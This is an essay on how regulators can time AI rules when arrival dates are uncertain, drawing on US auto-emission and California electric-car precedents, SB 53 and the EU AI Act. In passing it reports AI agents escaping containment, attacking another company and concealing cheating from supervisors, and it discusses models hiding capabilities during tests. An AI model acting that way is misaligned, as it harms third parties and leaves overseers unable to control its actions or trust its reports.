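A statement against the speaker's interest also deserves more weight, because a company rarely volunteers bad news about its own product unless the news is true. Ford's chief executive, for example, had little to gain when he admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. The analyst still has to check the audience, since an admission of weakness can help a company that is trying to avoid a rule.

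A developer's date can also be more believable if the developer has money at stake on meeting it. Northway's 2022 date would have been more believable than the same date in a press release if the company had agreed to refund its customers and pay Phoenix a large penalty for every month of delay. Spending is weaker evidence about timing if it pays off no matter when the product arrives.

A regulator should also avoid correcting a date twice. Some companies add a margin for delay before announcing a date, and a government forecaster may already have adjusted a developer's figure. The regulator can email the forecaster to ask how they arrived at the date, and whether it is the middle of their range or a date they are 90 percent sure of meeting.

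A developer's forecast date no longer needs discounting once someone has demonstrated the ability. After Anthropic announced Mythos, for example, the useful question was how well the model's cybersecurity abilities held up in independent tests.

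## Setting a rule's timing when the date is uncertain

A corrected forecast gives a regulator the probability that an ability will arrive by each of several dates. The rule still needs a date on which it becomes binding, or some other trigger. The best date depends on how much worse it is for the rule to start late than early.

### The cost of each error

Suppose that each month a rule binds before the ability arrives costs *a*, in paperwork, slower products and measures that turn out to be badly designed. Each month it binds after the ability arrives costs *b*, in harm the rule would have prevented. Now consider making the effective date one month later. If the ability has still not arrived, the change saves *a*. If it has arrived, the change costs *b*. Where F is the chance that the ability has arrived by the effective date, waiting another month is worthwhile as long as

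a × (1 − F) > b × F

The two sides are equal when F = a / (a + b), so expected cost is lowest if the rule starts to bind on the date by which the chance of arrival is a / (a + b). That chance is 50 percent if being early and being late cost the same, 20 percent if being late costs four times as much as being early, and 10 percent if it costs nine times as much.

If being late costs four times as much as being early, the 20 percent point is 18 months away, and the lead time is 24 months, then drafting should have begun six months ago. The table shows how much the delay matters, giving expected costs in units of *a*. It assumes the ability is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 90 months, which puts the 20 percent point at month 18.

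| Rule binds in | Chance the ability is already there | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 45 |
| 18 months | 20% | 36 |
| 24 months | 27% | 37 |
| 36 months | 40% | 45 |
| 45 months | 50% | 56 |

A regulator who starts drafting today will have a rule in 24 months, with an expected loss only about 3 percent above the minimum. Small errors in estimating the date by which the ability has a 20 percent chance of having arrived therefore matter little. Waiting until that chance is 50 percent raises the expected loss by more than half, and is worse than having the rule in force today. An agency can sometimes make up lost time by using its existing powers, as NHTSA did when its 2021 order on crash reports took effect within days.

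The formula gives no date if the chance that the ability will ever arrive is below 20 percent, because F then never reaches the required level. In that case, a regulator would do better to prepare a rule that starts only when there are signs of danger.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm builds up month by month, so it does not fit a single catastrophe soon after the ability arrives, which would do the same harm, H, whether the rule was a week late or a year late. In that case, waiting a month saves *a* if the ability does not arrive but risks H if it does. The rule should bind once the chance of arrival in the coming month, given that the ability has not already arrived, reaches about a / H. If the catastrophe would do as much harm as 200 months of early regulation, the threshold is 0.5 percent a month. In the 90-month example the monthly chance is already 1.1 percent,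 so the rule should bind now. A regulator who fears irreversible harm therefore needs an estimate of the danger in the next few months more than a central date.

The loss from each additional month early or late may also rise or fall. A one-month delay may do little harm if few people use the technology yet, while a three-year delay may do far more than 36 times as much. That is a reason to have the rule take effect earlier than the formula suggests. Early regulation can have the opposite pattern. If most of the cost is a one-time product redesign, being a year early costs little more than being a month early.

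The formula also treats the decision as final, although the regulator will learn more while waiting. A regulator can draft a rule before deciding when to bring it into force. Suppose each month of regulating too early causes a loss of one unit, each month of regulating too late causes a loss of four, and drafting the rule uses resources worth two. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that later tests will show the ability is close, and that a finished draft would then prevent a year's delay. The draft would prevent a loss of 48 units in that case, or 12 on average, which is six times what drafting used. Drafting can therefore be worth starting long before anyone is confident enough to make the rule binding.

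A rule can change the date it depends on. A compulsory wait between models could slow AI development, and companies could hurry to release products before a deadline. Rules can also speed up the technology needed to comply with them. A US cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that emission controls had tended to "meander along" until regulation sped up their development. A regulator should therefore use the probability of arrival with the planned rule in place, which may differ from a forecast that assumes no rule.

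### Car-emission deadlines in court

The secretary was talking about cars, which provide the best-documented case of a court weighing the risks of regulating too early and too late. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models by at least 90 percent compared with 1970 models. Companies could ask the EPA to suspend the limits for one year. The uncertain date was when companies would be able to comply, not when a danger would arrive, but the reasoning is the same. A limit that takes effect too early disrupts the industry, and one that takes effect too late allows avoidable pollution.

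The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the companies' requests in May 1972. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision reviewing the refusal, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), only one of the 500 test cars in the evidence had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. Ruckelshaus adjusted the companies' figures for wear, lead in gasoline and other factors, and predicted that the companies could comply in time.

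An EPA official, George Allen, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was safer than wrongly granting one. The agency could relax the limits later if nobody could meet them, but if it granted a suspension and the technology turned out to be ready, it would be too late to change back.

The judges disagreed because a late change could put a company that had prepared to comply at a disadvantage to its competitors. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM, and cars with the new controls drove less well. If GM failed to comply in 1974, the government would probably relax the limits, and Ford would have spent money preparing to build cleaner cars that buyers liked less. Mistakenly refusing a suspension could also have eliminated many jobs in an industry on which about one US job in seven depended. By contrast, the National Academy of Sciences had found that a one-year suspension would have only a small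 effect on total emissions, since 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars.

The court concluded that a wrong refusal was the greater risk. In the formula, that makes *a* larger than *b*, so the limits should bind only once the technology is more likely than not to be ready, although the judges gave no numbers. They also wrote that one must "distinguish between prediction and prophecy", and required an agency relying on a prediction to show that its method was reliable.

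The EPA's method did not pass. Its prediction rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car, for which the agency combined GM's engine emissions with the performance of catalysts tested mainly on Fords. The EPA gave no margin of error, although the Academy had put the error in the companies' data alone at 20 to 30 percent. The EPA also expected the Ford's emissions to fall as the car aged, but by the Academy's figure they would rise to 2.5 times their early level. A US agency that bases an AI deadline on a forecast could face similar questions in court.

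The judges sent the case back to the EPA, and Ruckelshaus chose a staged rule. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), suspended the limits for a year and set interim ones. The national limit for hydrocarbons fell from 3.0 to 1.5 grams per mile, which most models could meet without a catalytic converter. California, which had about a tenth of US sales, got a limit of 0.9, which he judged would require converters on every new passenger car. Companies would learn to mass-produce converters for one state before they had to install them nationwide, so a production failure would do less damage.

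Congress had meant the full limits to apply by 1976, but the government delayed them again. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) still credits the approach with getting manufacturers to introduce catalysts for the two pollutants in 1975, and catalysts that also controlled nitrogen oxides in 1981. The original deadline underestimated how long manufacturers would need, but it put useful pressure on them. Frontier AI rules could work the same way if they require a safeguard that nobody has perfected, such as a reliable way to monitor agents. This argument does not help regulators predict when a danger will arrive.

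### California's electric-car quotas

California's 1990 rule for zero-emission cars is a better model for correcting a date before it causes harm. It required the seven largest carmakers to make 2 percent of their new cars emission-free (in practice, battery-powered) from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003.

A developer's optimism contributed to those dates. Collantes and Sperling (2008), using about 50 interviews and the public record, found in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* that staff at the California Air Resources Board had seen little promise in battery cars before the 1990 rule. In January 1990 GM showed a prototype, the Impact. Its chairman said in a speech that the car could go 124 miles between charges, but that GM had accomplished "two-thirds" of what a marketable car needed. Many people later remembered the speech as a promise to sell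 electric cars by 1996, and the board wrote in its supporting document that GM planned to do so. A test drive impressed the official behind the rule more than the speech did.

The board knew its dates might be wrong and arranged a review every two years. For the third review, it set up an independent panel of four people with experience in battery technology. They visited nine battery makers, got written information from eleven others and talked to the carmakers. The California Air Resources Board's staff reported the panel's findings in *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (1996). The panel found that lead-acid batteries would be ready for 1998, but carmakers thought the batteries' short range would keep sales below the quotas. It also found that more advanced batteries could reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went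 wrong.

In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. The new start was two or three years after the panel's best case. The board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* justifies the choice with reasoning close to the formula, arguing that if the board kept 1998 and buyers rejected the cars, reversing course would be expensive and would probably set the program back by far more than five years. The carmakers also had to commit to 1998 production within months, so the board changed the rule before they had built what it required.

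In return for the delay, the companies signed binding agreements. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, these provided for up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries, cleaner gasoline cars nationwide from 2001, and damages for any breach. The board could also reinstate the 2 percent quota. These terms made the delay less attractive to a company that only wanted to avoid the rule.

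The review left some problems unsolved. The board's staff admitted that small firms that had invested in electric cars stood to lose from the delay. The penalty for being ahead therefore moved from carmakers to their suppliers. The panel was independent, but it had to learn about batteries largely from the companies that made them. The board also forecast poorly, announcing that the revised rule would put more than 800,000 electric vehicles on the state's roads by 2010, and California fell far short of that. The board weakened the program again in 1998, and by early 2003 it was held up in court.

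### Triggers, stages, sunsets and reviews

A fixed date is easy to understand and lets companies plan years ahead, which matters when they have to redesign factories or products. But it requires a good forecast, and companies can game it by rushing products out before the deadline or by preparing slowly and then asking for more time. The main alternatives reduce the need for an accurate forecast, but each has a weakness.

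| Design | What it requires | How people can game it | When it beats a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measurable warning sign and someone trusted to measure it | Run weak tests, or keep models just below the threshold | The date is very uncertain but the warning comes early enough |
| Staged duties | Duties that officials can introduce separately | Accept the cheap first stage and lobby against the rest | Some duties are cheap enough to start long before others |
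| Sunset clause | An expiry date and a legislature able to renew the rule in time | Block the renewal, or delay investment until the rule expires | Officials must act before they know which measures work |
| Scheduled review | Independent evidence and the power to change the rule | Do little and wait for the review to weaken the rule | Important evidence will arrive before the duties bind |

A trigger works only if

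time to detect the sign + lead time < time from the sign to the harm

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, so a model could cross the threshold up to three months before anyone notices. Confirming the result takes another month, and the duty takes effect six months after that, for a total of up to ten months. If harm could follow a year after the model crosses the threshold, the duty takes effect at least two months before then. If harm could follow in six months, the duty will take effect too late, even if everyone does what the rule requires.

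Legislators can shorten the lead time by passing the whole law in advance, with duties that take effect only once the threshold is crossed. They can also set the threshold lower. The length of task that AI models can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 6.8-fold in ten months. At that rate, if models became dangerous once they could complete 40-hour tasks, a trigger would have to be set at just under six hours to give ten months' warning. Such a low threshold would probably apply to many harmless models, so faster progress makes a trigger more like an early fixed date.

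The formula implies staged duties, because the harm from starting too early or too late differs for each duty. Publishing a safety plan is cheap, so requiring it too late might do 19 times as much harm as requiring it too early, which puts it at the 5 percent point. An audit might belong at the 20 percent point and a licensing system at the 50 percent point. In the 90-month example, the plan would be due in 4.5 months, the audit in 18 and the license in 45. Illinois has adopted a simple version, with audits starting a year after its disclosure duties.

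A rule can also expire when a specified event occurs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This avoids guessing how long Congress will need. But it gives anyone who likes the moratorium a reason to block that law, and without a final expiry date, a temporary rule could last indefinitely.

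Reviews can make a strict rule easier to adopt. Collantes and Sperling report that the promise of regular reviews and the long lead time reduced GM's opposition to California's quotas. GM's senior managers expected to negotiate the percentages down later, and the board did drop the early ones. The D.C. Circuit was more optimistic about flexibility, reasoning that a limited "safety valve" lets a regulator be firmer about everything else. That is plausible if the exception has strict conditions. Congress, for example, allowed the one-year suspension only for companies that had made "all good faith efforts" to comply, and did not provide for a second suspension.

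### Thresholds in current AI laws

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on a fixed date, but thresholds determine whom it covers. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

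A compute threshold measures danger imprecisely, but it can trigger a rule unusually quickly. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so regulators can learn that a model will cross the threshold before it exists. SB 53 takes advantage of this by covering developers that intend to reach its threshold. A test of dangerous abilities is more relevant, but it usually can't be run until there is a model to test.

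The threshold will become less accurate as the technology changes. The law will miss some dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power, and it will cover harmless ones if ordinary models start to use more. Counting fine-tuning and affiliates closes two loopholes, but a developer can still keep its training just below 10^26 operations. Under the revenue test, a start-up that grows quickly this year will not count as large until next year. The legislature noted that smaller companies' models may pose serious risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

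SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favor definitions based on computing power over ones based on abilities, which are harder to measure. The department can only recommend changes, so any update has to wait for the legislature.

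In principle, the EU's system can be updated faster. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model that it finds equally capable, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, so it can correct a bad threshold within the lead time. But this gives companies a single body to lobby and makes them less sure what the threshold will be in two years.

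Under SB 53, companies set their own thresholds for a model's abilities, run the tests and decide whether the model has crossed them. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Leaving these decisions to companies is reasonable while nobody knows which test is best, but a company that sets a high threshold can comply fully and still give the public little warning.

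A bill proposed in September 2026 would write AI abilities into the law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The summary gives no list of tasks, test or pass mark, so people could argue over which models qualify, as they do over AGI. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, and said in its headline that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

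Precursor traits are a good idea in principle, because a warning sign has to appear before the danger. Two abilities in the summary, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks, are specific enough to test. But a model may show them only when it is already causing harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the trait is first detected in such an attack, there is no lead time left. A more useful trigger would be a score on a controlled hacking test, set below the level needed for such an attack and measured before the developer gives its agents access to other computers.

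The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, so it does not rely on the trigger alone. Its penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, may deter people from building a banned system, but they also give people more reason to avoid finding out whether a system is banned.

### Getting better forecasts

Regulators can get better forecasts by asking for them in a form they can use and check. The EU has taken a step towards this with its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) based a sample company safety framework mainly on that code. The sample includes a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", where a company would say when it expects its models to reach the next level of risk. Regulators could score these estimates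 only if companies filed them in a standard form.

The form should name a milestone, such as a given score on a stated version of a hacking test, and specify the set-up and the tester. The company should then give the dates by which it sees a 20, 50 and 80 percent chance of reaching the milestone. The formula uses the 20 percent date when being late is four times as bad as being early. The company would file the form before it knew the result and update it every three months, and the regulator would keep each version. The forecasts could conveniently be added to filings under SB 53, which already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can specify another reasonable schedule.

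A company's internal evidence is more useful to a regulator than the date the company forecasts. California's board learned more from carmakers' confidential production plans, which showed that they could build about 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998, than from their public complaints. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be test results from unreleased models, including failed tests and how much effort went into each test. In the emissions case, Ruckelshaus complained that companies often did not describe the tested car adequately or repeat tests that gave surprising results, so a regulator should specify in advance which records it wants.

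An independent forecaster should see the same evidence. Congress commissioned the National Academy's study in the same law that set the emission limits, so an outside opinion was ready when the companies asked for a delay. But most outside panels' recent forecasts of AI progress were inaccurate, so it is better to publish the company's and the panel's forecasts side by side and ask each to explain any large gap.

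Opponents should also be able to question the method before the decision. In a separate opinion in the emissions case, Judge David Bazelon admitted that he lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the EPA's calculations. He wanted the agency to allow limited cross-examination and open its assumptions to challenge, even if that took another 30 days. For a rule with a lead time of two years, a month's delay would be worth accepting to find a mistake like the hypothetical GM car.

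The regulator can then score the filings with the same formula that sets the rule's date. For a 20 percent date, the forecaster gets one penalty point for every month the event comes after the date and four for every month it comes before. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score will file their true 20 percent date, for the same reason that the rule should take effect then. Published scores would let regulators give more weight to forecasters who do well. Because there are so few milestones, building a useful record would take several years.

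### When forecasts have consequences

A forecast that can bring a rule closer also gives the company a reason to sandbag, which means deliberately understating what its technology can do or will soon do. Suppose the developer in the 90-month example gains the equivalent of one point for every month that the rule is delayed. Its total cost is now lowest if it files the date by which

F = (a + 1) / (a + b) = 2/5

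With a = 1 and b = 4, the company presents its 40 percent date as its 20 percent date, and the regulator schedules the rule for month 36 instead of month 18. The expected cost to the public rises from 36 to 45. If the company gained four points a month, it would file the latest date it could. Scoring alone therefore produces honest forecasts only when the company cares more about its score than about the rule. A company that wants the rule has an incentive to file a date that is too early.

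Carmakers faced the same incentives. Collantes and Sperling write that carmakers tended to be conservative about what was possible, "aiming to dampen regulatory zeal". Some people at GM realized that regulators could use the company's optimism about the Impact against it. Companies can also sandbag by actually delaying the technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The case ended in a settlement. If regulators relax a rule because the slowest company can't meet it, they reward the company that tried least.

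A rule with a trigger depends on an accurate test rather than an accurate forecast. A developer could give a model too little time, poor tools or bad instructions, and then truthfully report that it failed. The model may also hide what it did. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating from the people supervising them. Independent testers need access to the model without its safeguards, enough time to get its best performance, and records of what it did.

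Laws can make sandbagging riskier. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. But the maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A deliberately cautious forecast would usually be hard to distinguish from an honest one, so a regulator would need the company's internal forecasts to prove a violation.

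The most practical protection is not to let a company's forecast set the rule's date directly. The company can supply evidence and a forecast, while an independent panel estimates the probability and the legislature decides how bad it would be for the rule to come too early compared with too late. A company that deliberately understates its abilities will still influence the panel, but it will have to mislead people who have seen its test results. Regulators can also deny extensions to companies that withheld evidence, as Congress did with its good-faith condition, and give credit to those that comply early, as California did for longer-range electric cars.
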